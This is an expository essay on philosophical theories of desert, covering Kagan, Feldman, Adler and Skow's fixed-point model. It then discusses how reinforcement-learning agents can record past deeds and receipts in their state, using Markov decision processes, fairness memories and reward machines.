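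Whether welfare counts separately from desert can change who should get a benefit. Suppose a sinner deserves a welfare level of 0 and has 2, a saint deserves 10 and has 8, and we can give either 5 units to the sinner or 1 unit to the saint. On the quadratic example function, helping the sinner adds 2.75 and helping the saint adds 1.15, so the sinner gets the benefit. If we keep only the part of the function that measures desert, helping the sinner subtracts 2.25 and helping the saint adds 0.15, so the saint gets it. When every option has the same total welfare, dropping welfare as a separate value doesn't change how the options rank.

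### Babies and the Desert Monster

One argument for pluralism is that desert does not apply to babies, yet their welfare is valuable and we have reason to share scarce goods equally among them. So desert cannot be the only value. A monist can accept this, since monism is a view about cases where desert does apply. But it would be strange if a child's welfare had value in itself only until the child became responsible for its actions.

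Malcai and Segev think this counts somewhat against monism but doesn't refute it, because some values may depend on conditions. Many people think pleasure is good in itself except when it is taken in someone else's pain, and welfare might similarly be good except when it is undeserved. Whichever side is right, a formula must not assign babies a desert level of 0. On the quadratic example function, a baby's welfare of 50 would then have a value of −75, so the baby's happiness would make the world worse.

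Their main argument against monism is a case they call the Desert Monster. Two decent people each have 500 units of welfare, which is what they deserve. One of them does a good deed that raises the level she deserves to 510 but creates no new welfare. A reasonable compromise is to leave each person 5 units short, with 505 for her and 495 for him. She then keeps doing good deeds, such as feeding starving sea turtles, while he does nothing wrong. By the time she deserves 1,500, they are 1,000 units short between them, and splitting that shortfall equally gives her all 1,000 available units and leaves him with none.

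Because total welfare is fixed, the quadratic example function gives the same result, even though it counts welfare as well as desert. Dividing the welfare in proportion to desert would leave him 250 units at that point, but his share would still approach zero as her good deeds accumulated. Malcai and Segev conclude that we need equality or priority as a separate value. On the quadratic function, even a weak priority for the worse off would give him some welfare, since moving the first unit to him loses only 0.1 of desert value. But moving 100 units loses 1,000, so giving him a decent life might require a strong priority.

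In a variation, the virtuous woman is bad at turning resources into welfare, so each further transfer greatly lowers his welfare and barely raises hers. These transfers seem wrong partly because they reduce total welfare, which suggests that welfare also counts separately from desert.

A monist could reply that what anyone can deserve is limited. Malcai and Segev find a cutoff arbitrary, because good deeds beyond it would earn nothing. But the deserved level could keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts, approaching a limit without reaching it. If the limit were 700, every turtle would earn her something, but if both people fell equally short of what they deserve, she would never get more than 600 and he would never get less than 400. This removes the most extreme result, if we accept that the thousandth good deed earns much less than the first.

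Malcai and Segev think both positions have drawbacks, but trust the reaction to the Desert Monster more than the one to Twin Peaks. Kagan doesn't specify how much his saint and sinner deserve, so readers may imagine levels that already seem reasonable all things considered. The words "saint" and "sinner" may also influence them. These are good reasons to doubt that equality never counts, though they don't show how much it should count when it conflicts with desert.

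### Giving more weight to gains for the deserving

In 1999, Richard Arneson proposed a pluralist theory in which a gain has more moral value the larger it is, the worse off its recipient would otherwise be over a lifetime, and the more the recipient deserves it. Malcai and Segev use the name *prioritarian desert* for the idea that gains count for more when they go to more deserving people.

Without the other parts of Arneson's theory, this idea has the same fault as multiplying welfare by desert, because it implies that someone only slightly more deserving than another person should get everything. It also implies that, if resources were unlimited, the best world would give even the most evil person unlimited welfare.

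Priority for the worse off corrects the first result. Suppose two people have desert scores of 20 and 19, which measure how deserving they are, not their welfare. If each person adds their score times the square root of their welfare to the outcome's value, the best division of 100 units of welfare is about 52.6 and 47.4.

In 2007 Arneson also explained "more deserving" differently. On this account, the person with the strongest claim to a benefit is the one whose gain would do most to bring everyone's welfare into proportion with their desert. This avoids giving everything to one person, but Malcai and Segev would call it comparative desert.

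Arneson rejects Kagan's peaks because he finds their implication about windfalls implausible. If everyone had exactly what they deserved, and the discovery of huge oilfields then made it possible to triple everyone's welfare, the tripling would be worse in terms of desert on Kagan's graphs. Weber answers that the level people deserve could rise with their society's resources, much as a fair reward for a child who takes out the garbage depends on the family's means. Weber and Arneson would then both welcome the oil. Weber thinks his version does better than Arneson's in a case where the country seizes the oilfields from another country, because its citizens would then have more than they deserve even if their shares were in proportion to their desert.

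### Desert and the strength of claims

In *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, Adler (2016) asks whether desert could affect the strength of people's claims to benefits. In his framework, a person has a claim in favour of one outcome over another if she would be better off in the first. When claims conflict, their strength depends on how much each person could gain or lose and how well off each is. A natural addition is that, other things being equal, the more deserving person has the stronger claim. Adler calls this Priority for the More Deserving.

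The principle works well as long as our choice doesn't affect how deserving anyone is. If it does, the principle can favour an outcome that is worse for everybody. Adler's example again multiplies a desert score by the square root of welfare.

| | Sofia's welfare and score | Gabriel's welfare and score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 100 and 2 | 25 and 3 | 20 + 15 = 35 |
| Second outcome | 98 and 3 | 24 and 2 | 29.7 + 9.8 = 39.5 |

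Sofia and Gabriel are both worse off in the second outcome, but it has the higher value. The problem does not depend on this particular formula:

1. In the first outcome, Gabriel is more deserving but has less. By Priority for the More Deserving, it would be better if he had 100 and Sofia had 25.
2. This would still be better if both then lost a little, leaving him with 98 and her with 24, provided the losses are small enough.
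3. An impartial theory must be indifferent if Sofia and Gabriel now exchange positions completely, including their desert scores. That produces the second outcome, which must therefore be better than the first.

One can avoid the contradiction by denying that sufficiently small losses leave the ranking unchanged, but Adler shows that desert can then only break ties. In the published version of the paper, *Prioritarianism* (2018), he calls prioritarianism with desert-weighted claims a "non-starter".

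This verdict is too strong for desert in general. The conflict does not arise if a choice leaves people's desert unchanged, as may happen when a hospital chooses between patients based on their past conduct, though a government choosing between schools or prison regimes might well affect how deserving people are. Adler's conclusion is also limited to justice, which he thinks depends only on how outcomes compare for each person. He allows that Kagan's peaks might describe some other part of morality. A desert theorist can therefore accept a small loss of welfare for a better match with desert. That loss is harder to accept when the match improved only because Sofia, who is well off, became more deserving while Gabriel, who is badly off, became less so.

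### Priority as a kind of desert

Kagan wants desert to replace priority. In *Priority and Desert*, Rendall (2013) argues instead that priority is a form of desert. He uses "desert" broadly, for any claim to a benefit, whether or not the person has earned it. People who are worse off than others through no fault of their own have stronger claims, so benefits to them add more value to the world. If nothing else affects people's claims, the result is a version of the priority view.

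This can change the decision when there is risk, though when the outcomes are certain and the population is fixed, it may seem to be only a new explanation for helping the worse off. Suppose two boys are losing their sight, and a safe operation would leave each with a welfare of 0.8. A new operation has an even chance of leaving both at 1 or both at 0.65. In a second case, the new operation would certainly leave one boy at 1 and the other at 0.65. If we value each boy's final welfare separately and average over the chances, the new operation has the same value in both cases, however much priority we give to the worse off. Rendall thinks we may choose the new operation in the first case but should be more reluctant to choose it in the second, where one boy gains at the other's expense.

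If benefits to the badly off always count for more, and existence is a benefit, it can be better to create a huge number of people with poor lives than a smaller number with very good ones, even if total welfare is somewhat lower. Rendall's account avoids this conclusion because it gives the worse off stronger claims only when we could improve their position, and people who don't exist have no position to improve.

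## From deeds to a deserved level

The formulas all take a person's desert level, d, as given. Applying one to a real person requires working out d from the facts of that person's life. Arrhenius lists the facts that count on Feldman's theory: a person's moral worth, conscientious efforts, rights and legitimate claims, and whether they have received too much or too little in the past.

### Feldman's factors

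Feldman's case of the Haves and the Have Nots can't show how much each factor matters, because every factor favours the Have Nots. Suppose instead that Nora is kind, works hard and has already had a very happy life, while Otto is lazy and unkind, and his life has been miserable since a thief took everything he owned. Moral worth and effort favour Nora, and rights and past receipt favour Otto. A theory needs weights for these factors before it can assign a deserved level to Nora or Otto.

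Some philosophers want a shorter list of desert bases. Wojciech Sadurski held that effort is the only one, because effort is within our control and success depends partly on luck. McLeod (1995), in *On being deserving*, a dissertation Feldman supervised, objects that someone who suffers a brutal assault deserves sympathy and compensation, but not because of any effort. McLeod's list adds innocent suffering, need and being a person to Feldman's factors.

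The formulas must count what a person has already received only once. Suppose a woman deserves 50 units of welfare in each half of her life but gets only 20 in the first half. If we assess the halves separately, the shortfall raises what she deserves in the second half from 50 to 80. But if w (the welfare she receives) and d (the welfare she deserves) cover her whole life, d stays at 100 because w already reflects the missing 30 units. Raising d to 130 would count the same shortfall twice.

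### Whether people must be responsible for the base

Several philosophers, including Rawls and Sadurski, have held that people can deserve something only because of a feature they are responsible for having. McLeod gives supporting examples. A cashier who hands over money at gunpoint deserves no blame for the shop's loss, and a student deserves no praise for an excellent paper that her roommate wrote for her.

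In Feldman's counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a group of diners fall ill because a restaurant served them spoiled food. They deserve compensation for the harm, but they aren't responsible for suffering it. They would deserve less if they were, and if they had poisoned themselves to collect the money, the restaurant would owe them nothing.

*The connection between responsibility and desert* (Smilansky 1996) defends that connection against Feldman by distinguishing two ways in which responsibility can be a condition for desert. One rule that would fit all the cases above is that everyone deserves a certain starting level, which only things they are responsible for can raise or lower. Under this rule, the poisoning lowers the diners' welfare without changing what they deserve. If a diner deserves 20 and the illness lowers her welfare from 20 to 15, d stays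 at 20, and compensation that restores the 5 units adds 6.25 on the quadratic example function.

So the diners example refutes the original principle, which covers everything people can deserve, but it doesn't show that bad luck can change d itself. Feldman's starting level of 100 units is a clearer counterexample for a theory of welfare, since nobody is responsible for being a person.

This matters a great deal if nobody is truly responsible for anything, as some philosophers think. McLeod discusses Samuel Scheffler's suggestion that political philosophers avoid desert partly because they have unspoken doubts about free agency, and replies that victims might deserve compensation even in a world without free will. That seems right, but under the starting-level rule everyone in such a world would deserve the same amount, so Ana's thirty years of nursing and Berit's thirty years of fraud would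 make no difference to what they deserve.

### Whether the base must come first

Many philosophers also hold that a desert base can't lie in the future. Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* examines a version of this view in which what a person deserves at a given time cannot be based on something they do or suffer only later. This would explain what seems wrong with *pre-punishment*, punishing someone for a crime they have not yet committed.

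Kaiserman adapts an example that Christopher New published in 1992. Ben, a sheriff, knows that Algy will break the speed limit tomorrow on a remote road, and that nobody will be able to punish him afterwards. Ben jails him for a night. Algy gets out in the morning and speeds. Ben doesn't jail him to prevent the speeding, so this differs from detaining a dangerous person.

The wording of the principle matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a future criminal already has the property of being such that he will commit a crime. If the rule required only that people already have the property that makes them deserving, Algy would pass the test today. Kaiserman's version avoids this because it concerns the time of the deed.

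Feldman offered two counterexamples, which McLeod retells. In the first, a charity sends terminally ill children to Disneyland, and many people think the children deserve the trip because of what they are going to suffer, even if they have not suffered yet. In the second, a soldier volunteers for a dangerous mission, and the army honours him before he leaves. One could reply that the soldier deserves the honour for having volunteered. Kaiserman answers that if the soldier backed out at the last minute, many people would feel that he had never deserved it, even if he had volunteered sincerely.

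This answer isn't decisive. Suppose the war ends an hour before the mission, so the soldier never goes. He still hasn't done the dangerous deed, but it would be harsh to say he never deserved the honour. Perhaps volunteering is the base after all, and if he backs out, that is a later failure that counts against him. The children are a better counterexample, although some of them have already suffered a good deal by the time of the trip.

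Someone can reject the principle and still oppose pre-punishment. Feldman did, objecting that punishing someone in advance in effect gives them permission to commit the crime. Kaiserman disagrees, because punishing Algy beforehand no more makes his speeding permissible than punishing him afterwards would. Smilansky objects that Algy can still choose not to speed, and that punishing him while he has that chance fails to respect him as a moral agent. New replied that if we know what he will choose, waiting is an empty gesture. Kaiserman concludes that nothing is wrong with pre-punishment in principle, but that the conditions for it will rarely arise, because the authorities would have to know beyond reasonable doubt both that the crime will happen and that they won't be able to punish it justly afterwards.

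### If desert can rest on later facts

Some theories of desert ignore the order of events. On what Kagan calls the whole life view, how deserving people are depends on their lifetime virtue, and whether they get what they deserve depends on their lifetime welfare. Algy's night in jail then has the same value whether it comes before or after the speeding. Carlson reports in a note to *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert* that Feldman also counts future receipt of good and bad as relevant to desert, and he expects Feldman to treat future efforts the same way.

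This is no problem for an axiology that ranks whole possible worlds, since a world includes its future. But it means that history up to now may not determine what anyone deserves. Suppose two twenty-year-olds have lived identical lives so far, but one will later rescue a family from a fire while the other walks past. On the whole life view, they may already differ in desert, even though a perfect record of their lives up to now would not distinguish them. Anyone who has to act now can only estimate d. Kaiserman thinks we often know what people will do, but notes that we have no records of the future, so we can't look for fingerprints or eyewitnesses.

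In *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, Greene (2022) argues that courts sometimes go further and punish people for crimes that never happen. Police follow John as he drives to his ex-wife's house, and arrest him for attempted murder as he approaches it with a gun. On one reading of the law, he is punished for the murder he would have committed if they hadn't stopped him. This reading explains why someone who freely abandons the plan has a defence under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on in writing their criminal laws. On the other reading, John's crime is his intention and the steps he has already taken, so the base is in the past. If the first reading is correct, and applies to desert as well as to law, even a complete history of the world, including its future, might not determine what John deserves.

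Another option is to leave deeds out of the desert base altogether. *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck* defends the possibility of pre-punishment by denying that luck affects blame. It adds that bad character would then be enough for blame, even before the person forms a wrongful intention. The base would then be a fact about the person's present state.

### Kagan's circle

Kagan described a logical problem with basing desert on moral worth in "Indeterminate Desert", a 2006 essay in *The Good, the Right, Life and Death*, a collection in Feldman's honour. If moral worth affects desert, what people deserve depends partly on whether they act rightly. But if we ought to give people what they deserve, whether we act rightly depends partly on what they deserve. What they deserve depends in turn on whether they act rightly, which may depend on whether they treat us as we deserve.

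Skow (2012), in *A Solution to the Problem of Indeterminate Desert*, uses Kagan's simplest model to explain the problem. In this model, the only duty is to give others what they deserve, and the only things anyone can deserve are love and hate. People deserve love if they do their duty and hate if they don't.

Suppose Frank and Stella love each other. If both deserve love, each is giving the other what they deserve, so both are good and therefore deserve love. If both deserve hate, each is failing to give the other what they deserve, so both are bad and therefore deserve hate. Both answers are consistent, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

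If Frank loves Stella and she hates him, there is no consistent answer about what each of them deserves. Suppose Stella deserves love. Then Frank is good for loving her and deserves love, so Stella is bad for hating him and deserves hate. Now suppose she deserves hate. Then Frank is bad for loving her and deserves hate, so Stella is good for hating him and deserves love. Each assumption leads to its opposite, as in versions of the liar paradox.

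The same reasoning gives a strange result when they hate each other, because the answers treat them differently even though their situations are the same.

| Frank and Stella's feelings | Consistent answers |
|---|---|
| Each loves the other | Both deserve love, or both deserve hate |
| Each hates the other | Frank deserves love and Stella hate, or the reverse |
| Frank loves Stella, Stella hates Frank | None |

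Kagan concluded that a theory with this kind of indeterminacy must be false, because it leaves open how we should treat Frank. Skow isn't sure this is so bad. If you promise someone a red rose and bring one on the border between red and orange, it may be indeterminate whether you kept your promise, and so how they ought to treat you. Skow thinks the case with no answer is worse, because the model implies that Frank can't love Stella while she hates him, and this is obviously possible.

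Some of these circles would disappear if desert depended only on earlier deeds. What Stella deserves today would then depend on what she did before today, and whether those acts were right would depend on what others deserved at the time. The chain would end at somebody's first deed. But this doesn't help on the whole life view, where Stella's desert also depends on how she treats Frank later.

### Skow's fixed-point theory

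Skow keeps the circularity and ensures that there is always exactly one consistent answer by making two changes to the model, both of which are needed.

The first is to add duties that have nothing to do with desert, such as a duty not to harm people. This doesn't help if people must do all their duties perfectly to deserve love, because Frank and Stella may have done all their other duties. Whether they deserve love then still depends on how they treat each other, and both answers remain possible.

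The other change is to allow degrees of desert and of right action. Separate levels aren't enough, because Frank and Stella could each be at a threshold where doing this one duty perfectly would move them up a level. If each gave the other the love deserved at the higher level, it would be consistent to put both at the higher level or both at the lower one. Skow therefore uses every real number from 0 to 1, so that there is no next level.

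On this scale, love of degree 1 is perfect love, 0 is perfect hatred and ½ is indifference. Suppose Stella deserves love of degree D and Frank gives her love of degree l. His score for this duty is 1 if l equals D, 0 if l is as far from D as it could be, and falls in a straight line in between. Skow's equations for it reduce to

Φ(D, l) = 1 − |l − D| / m

where m is the larger of D and 1 − D. Frank's overall degree of right action is the average of this score and his scores for his other duties. The degree of love he deserves equals that average.

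Suppose Frank and Stella love each other fully, and each has four other duties with scores that add up to 3. First suppose that both deserve love of degree 1. Full love is then exactly right, so each scores 1 for it and averages (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8. Next suppose that each deserves only 0.8. Full love is now slightly too much, so the score for it falls to 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 and the average falls to 3.75/5 = 0.75. Each round replaces the supposed level x with 1 − 1/(5x), as long as x is at least ½.

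| Round | Starting from 1 | Starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.727 | 0.714 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.720 |

Both columns approach (5 + √5)/10, or about 0.724. This number is a *fixed point*, meaning that if we suppose Frank and Stella each deserve it, the calculation returns the same number. The rounds are steps in the calculation and don't represent changes in Frank and Stella over time.

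The case that previously had no answer now has one too. If Frank loves Stella fully, she hates him completely, and their other scores are unchanged, Frank deserves about 0.667 and Stella 0.6. Stella scores 0 for her treatment of Frank, which leaves her with 3/5. Frank scores only a third for his treatment of her, because he loves her much more than she deserves.

Loving people too much counts against Frank because Skow's measure treats excess and shortfall alike. If he and Stella each loved the other only to degree 0.8, both would score 1 for that love and deserve 0.8, so they would be more deserving if they loved each other less. Skow chose the measure for simplicity. Discussing its counterpart in the consequentialist version, Skow says the approach can be adapted to the more plausible view that too much is better than too little.

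### How many other duties the proof needs

Skow's proof uses the contraction mapping theorem. A contraction is a rule that moves any two points closer together by at least some fixed proportion. It can't have two fixed points, which are points the rule leaves where they are, because the distance between them wouldn't shrink. By the theorem, if the range has no gaps, like the numbers from 0 to 1, applying the rule repeatedly always closes in on a fixed point.

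In the appendix, Skow assumes at least four other duties. A change in what Stella deserves can change Frank's score for loving her by up to four times as much. With four other duties, averaging divides this effect by five, so each round reduces the distance between any two suppositions to at most four-fifths of what it was.

With only one other duty, the result can fail. Suppose Frank and Stella have each performed that duty perfectly and love each other fully. If both deserve 1, full love scores 1, and the average of 1 and 1 is 1. If both deserve ½, full love is as wrong as possible and scores 0, and the average of 1 and 0 is ½. Both answers are consistent, so Kagan's indeterminacy returns. Two other duties aren't enough either. If their scores add up to 1.5, deserved levels of ⅔ and ½ are both consistent.

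Skow guessed that a better mathematician could make do with fewer than four, and saw no philosophical lesson in the number. Three are enough, because averaging then divides the effect by four, and the effect reaches its maximum of four only when someone gives full love or full hatred to a person who deserves exactly ½. Any two different suppositions therefore still move closer together, which on a closed range guarantees a single fixed point. Skow also allows some duties to weigh more than others. Whether every case has a single answer then depends on the share of the average that comes from giving people what they deserve. Every case has exactly one answer if that share is at most a quarter, but for any larger share some cases have more than one.

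### The version for consequentialists

Act consequentialists can't add other duties, because they think our only duty is to bring about the best outcome. They still face the circle if desert affects which outcome is best. Suppose an outcome is better the closer people are to getting what they deserve. Then Frank's best option is to love Stella if she deserves love and to hate her if she deserves hate. When they love each other, both original answers are again consistent. Skow adds that the problem remains even if love itself is valuable, alongside desert.

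The solution is to add other grounds of desert instead of other duties. Frank may deserve more because he has received too little in the past, or just because he is a person. Skow gives each ground a number from 0 to 1 and averages these with the degree to which Frank acts rightly. That degree is 1 if he does the best he can, 0 if he does the worst he can, and in between otherwise. The calculation has the same form as before. If the numbers for four other grounds add up to 3 and Frank and Stella love each other fully, each again deserves about 0.724 but now acts rightly only to a degree of about 0.618.

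Averaging assumes that the grounds don't affect one another. Skow acknowledges that this isn't always so, but thinks it holds for the grounds he mentions. The assumption is less plausible for some of Feldman's other factors. Hard work normally makes people more deserving, but a burglar who spends months planning a robbery doesn't deserve more for the effort.

The limit of a quarter is also more restrictive here, since it now applies to the share of desert that comes from acting rightly. If that share is exactly a quarter, two people who are alike on all other grounds can differ in desert by at most 0.25, even if one always does the best she can and the other always does the worst. The one who always does the worst deserves hatred, meaning a desert level below ½, only if his other grounds average less than ⅔. Anyone who thinks wickedness alone can make someone deserve to suffer will want acting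 rightly to count for more.

A different measure would allow this. If we score Frank's treatment of Stella as 1 − |l − D|, without dividing by m, a change in what she deserves changes his score by at most the same amount, so there is always a single answer as long as acting rightly is not the only ground of desert. But if Stella deserves exactly ½, Frank now scores ½ for hating her completely, although he could not have treated her worse.

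## Recording deeds in an agent's state

The two hospital patients, Ana and Berit, are in the same condition after opposite careers, so a description of the present leaves out what they deserve. Robert Nozick made a similar complaint about many theories of economic justice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguished *current time-slice principles*, which judge a distribution by who has how much at a given moment, from *historical principles*, which also consider how people came to have it.

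The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the complaint with three possible distributions of income among three people.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| Second distribution | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| Third distribution | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

Someone who wants the highest total income will choose the second distribution. An egalitarian will choose the first, and so will anyone who follows Rawls in maximising the lowest income. All of them can decide by looking only at the incomes. But suppose that in the second distribution A is B's slave and C is the overseer, in the first B and C exploit A in much the same way for one week a month, and in the third A is free. These facts surely matter to which distribution is just, although they don't change any number in the table.

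Nozick held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired by just steps, such as voluntary exchange. Applying this view requires a record of how each holding passed from one owner to the next, whereas applying a desert theory requires a record of what people did. Nozick classed desert among the *patterned* principles, which match people's shares to some feature of those people. In *Nozick*, Schmidtz (2012) argues that time-slice principles face a major problem but that not all patterned principles are time-slice principles. Desert based on past deeds, for example, is clearly patterned but not time-slice.

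The problem with Ana and Berit arises whenever a desert theory gives different values to two histories that end in the same bare state. No function of the bare state, however complicated, can match both values. An agent's designers decide what its states contain, so they can prevent this by adding a record of the past.

### States and the Markov property

Computer scientists usually model an agent of this kind with a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward signal, which is a number the agent receives at each step. The agent tries to choose actions that maximize the expected total reward.

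*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge if the battery is low. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for running out of power. The state has the *Markov property*, which means that once we know the current charge and the robot's next action, earlier events make no difference to what happens next. The robot therefore doesn't need to record how its battery ran down.

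The chapter treats the property as a restriction on the state, not on the process it describes. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) give the practical version, in which anything the agent should have remembered counts as part of the state.

An agent can convert any value function on histories into a function of states by using the whole history so far as the new state. After each step, the agent appends the latest action and the latest bare state to this history. The Markov property holds because the new state already contains everything that has happened.

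An agent that values only states can therefore act on any theory that depends on the past, including theories of desert. This doesn't support those theories, since the same method would work for an agent that valued revenge or cared which day of the week people were born on. Whether a theory of desert keeps its meaning when rewritten this way is a separate question.

The method also requires a very large state space. With two actions and two possible bare states, the number of possible histories quadruples at each step and passes a trillion after 20 steps. Within a single run, no history occurs twice, because each is longer than the last. This seriously handicaps an agent that learns from experience, because such learning relies on similar situations recurring.

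### How much of the history to keep

*Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) notes that compressing the history is optional, since the full history is always a sufficient state. A shorter summary can make the problem easier, but it has to meet certain conditions. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, consider an agent that keeps a summary and updates it at each step, using only the old summary, its latest action and what it observes next. They call the summary an *information state* if two conditions hold:

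- *Value.* For any action, the expected reward signal given the summary is the same as the expected reward signal given the whole history.
- *Prediction.* For any action, the probabilities of the next summary given the current one are the same as those given the whole history.

If both conditions hold, an agent that uses only the summary can do as well as the best agent that uses the whole history.

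Many natural summaries of the past leave out information the agent will need later. A summary of only the last ten steps omits a deed done eleven steps ago, even if nobody has rewarded it yet. A note that one worker is further below what she deserves than another may be enough to decide who should get today's bonus. But once she has received it, the agent can't work out from the note whether she is still further behind, because the note doesn't include the amounts.

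How much the summary must record about each person depends on the formula for desert-adjusted value. On the product formula, w × d, where w is what a person has and d is what they deserve, giving someone b units adds b × d, so the agent can choose a recipient using only d. On the quadratic example function, it adds b + 0.1b(d − w) − 0.05b², so the agent needs only the gap d − w for each person. With Skow's function, the agent needs both w and d, because the same gap can give different results. Giving 5 units adds about 2.9 if the recipient has 5 and deserves 10, but about 2.7 if the recipient has 15 and deserves 20.

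### Two workers and two registers

Suppose Ines and Jonas each have 10 units of welfare and deserve 10. Ines then stays up all night to save her workplace from a flood, which raises the level she deserves to 20. (Which deeds raise this level, and by how much, depends on the theory of desert.) Every week for six weeks, an agent must give one of them a bonus worth 5 units. They spend the money on evenings out, which count towards their welfare over the whole period but are not recorded in the bare state.

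The agent keeps two registers for each worker. One records what the worker deserves and goes up after a deed. The other records the welfare the worker has received and goes up by 5 after a bonus. For the quadratic example function, these registers meet both of Sinha and Mahajan's conditions.

In the first week, Ines is 10 units short of what she deserves. The bonus would add 8.75 to the value of the outcome if she got it and 3.75 if Jonas did, so she gets it. In the second week she is 5 units short, and the bonus would add 6.25 if she got it and 3.75 if Jonas did, so she gets it again. She then has what she deserves, and the two workers share the remaining four bonuses equally.

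Without the register of receipts, Ines appears to be 10 units short every week, so the agent gives her every bonus. It rewards the same deed six times, and would continue even if Jonas did something that raised his deserved level by 9.

| Registers | Bonuses to Ines | Bonuses to Jonas | Final welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeds and receipts | 4 | 2 | 30 and 20 | 40 |
| Receipts only | 3 | 3 | 25 and 25 | 37.5 |
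| Deeds only | 6 | 0 | 40 and 10 | 30 |

An agent that records only receipts treats the workers as equally deserving and gives them equal shares. Judged by desert, it does better than the agent that records only deeds. Adding a record of good deeds to an agent that doesn't track payments can therefore make it less just.

The register of receipts has to include what people get from others. If Jonas's neighbours take up a collection for him, the agent must record it or it will give him too much. In an example of Nozick's, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000 that no central distributor gave him. Nozick used the example to argue that maintaining any pattern of distribution requires continual interference in people's lives. An agent with complete registers would indeed have a new reason to redistribute after almost every gift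 or sale.

If the reward each week is the change in the outcome's value, each bonus counts once. The six bonuses then add 25 in all, raising the value from 15 just after the flood to 40. If the reward were instead the outcome's total value each week, a bonus in the first week would count six times and one in the last week would count once.

### Fairness over a whole history

Researchers working on fairness in machine learning arrived at a similar construction. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) begins with two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccine doses over four months. One sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan, but the first leaves B with nothing for two months. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID vaccines,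 aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past allocations into account.

In their framework, a *status function* takes a history and gives a number for how well each person has done in it, and an aggregation function combines these numbers into a score. The researchers define several kinds of fairness by when the scoring takes place:

- *Long-term fairness* depends only on the score at the end.
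- *Periodic fairness* combines scores from regular intervals, such as every month.
- *Anytime fairness* combines scores from every step.
- *Bounded fairness* combines scores from points that meet some condition, such as the delivery of each million doses.

A desert-adjusted axiology fits this framework if each person's status is V(w, d) and the aggregation function adds up the results. Long-term fairness then resembles Kagan's whole life view, on which it doesn't matter when people get what they deserve. Anytime fairness would count a twenty-year delay in a reward as a defect. For this to work, the history must include people's deeds. The paper's examples don't include any, since a person's status is just the number of doughnuts or loans they have received.

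Alamdari and colleagues make such a status function depend only on the current state by adding a memory with a starting value and a rule for updating it. They prove that a finite memory can do this only if the function has a finite number of possible values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise which histories produce each value. An unlimited count of good deeds fails this test because it can take infinitely many values. A deserved level that keeps rising towards a ceiling without reaching it, one possible answer to the Desert Monster, fails for the same reason. Alamdari and colleagues note that in practice a run may end before the limit on memory matters.

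The FairQCM algorithm is based on Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and corrects its estimates as it goes. Adding a memory greatly increases the number of states the agent has to learn about. But the memory doesn't affect how the environment behaves, and the algorithm has the rule for updating it. After each real step, it can compute what would have happened if the memory had contained different numbers, and learn from those hypothetical cases too. For example, if Ines gets a bonus when each worker has received 10 units, the agent can also learn what the bonus would have been worth if she had already received 15.

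Alamdari and colleagues prove that the basic version of FairQCM learns the best policy under standard conditions. FairQCM must choose the imagined memories before it sees the result of its action. If it generated extra cases only after winning a lottery, for example, it would overestimate the chance of winning.

In one experiment, a doughnut shop has five customers, each of whom is at the counter 80 per cent of the time. At each of 100 steps, the server offers a fresh doughnut to one customer, and it goes to waste if that customer isn't there. The score rises with the logarithm of the number each customer has received, which favours even shares. Across ten runs, FairQCM achieved a higher average score than the other learning agents, including one that stored the same counts but didn't use imagined cases and a recurrent neural network that had to learn what to remember.

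The researchers also simulated a bank that lends to four people over 40 steps. Two belong to a group that starts with a 50 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and two to a group that starts at 90 per cent. The more the two groups differ in the number of loans they receive, the lower the fairness score. FairQCM again did best, and every method reached the required profit margin of 10 per cent.

In the lending experiment, the agent's memory held only the difference between the groups, which was enough because the fairness score depends on that same difference. In the doughnut shop, storing only the difference would lose information the score needs, since counts of 1 and 0 have the same difference as counts of 11 and 10 but a very different score. These are small simulations in which the designers had already chosen a suitable memory, so they are better evidence about how quickly an agent can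 learn to use a record than about what the record should contain.

### Reward machines

The idea of adding memory to the state goes back at least to the 1990s. FairQCM adapts an algorithm that Toro Icarte and colleagues developed for *reward machines*, which they introduced in 2018. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, moves between them as it reads labels for events, and outputs a reward signal at each move. The agent chooses its actions based on both the environment's state and the machine's (*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

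A simple machine for desert would have two internal states, "nothing due" and "bonus due". A good deed moves it to "bonus due". A bonus then produces a reward signal of 1 and returns it to "nothing due", while a bonus when nothing is due produces 0. This avoids rewarding one deed repeatedly, but the machine records two deeds in a row as one. A machine that counts up to five unpaid deeds needs six states. A pushdown machine also has a stack, a store that can grow without limit, so it can count any number of unpaid deeds by one worker. But one stack can't keep two independent counts, so Ines and Jonas would each need their own.

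Recent versions relax other limits. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) draws rewards from probability distributions instead of fixing them, which would help if the same bonus did people more good on some occasions than on others. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) uses probabilities in place of definite symbols and internal states.

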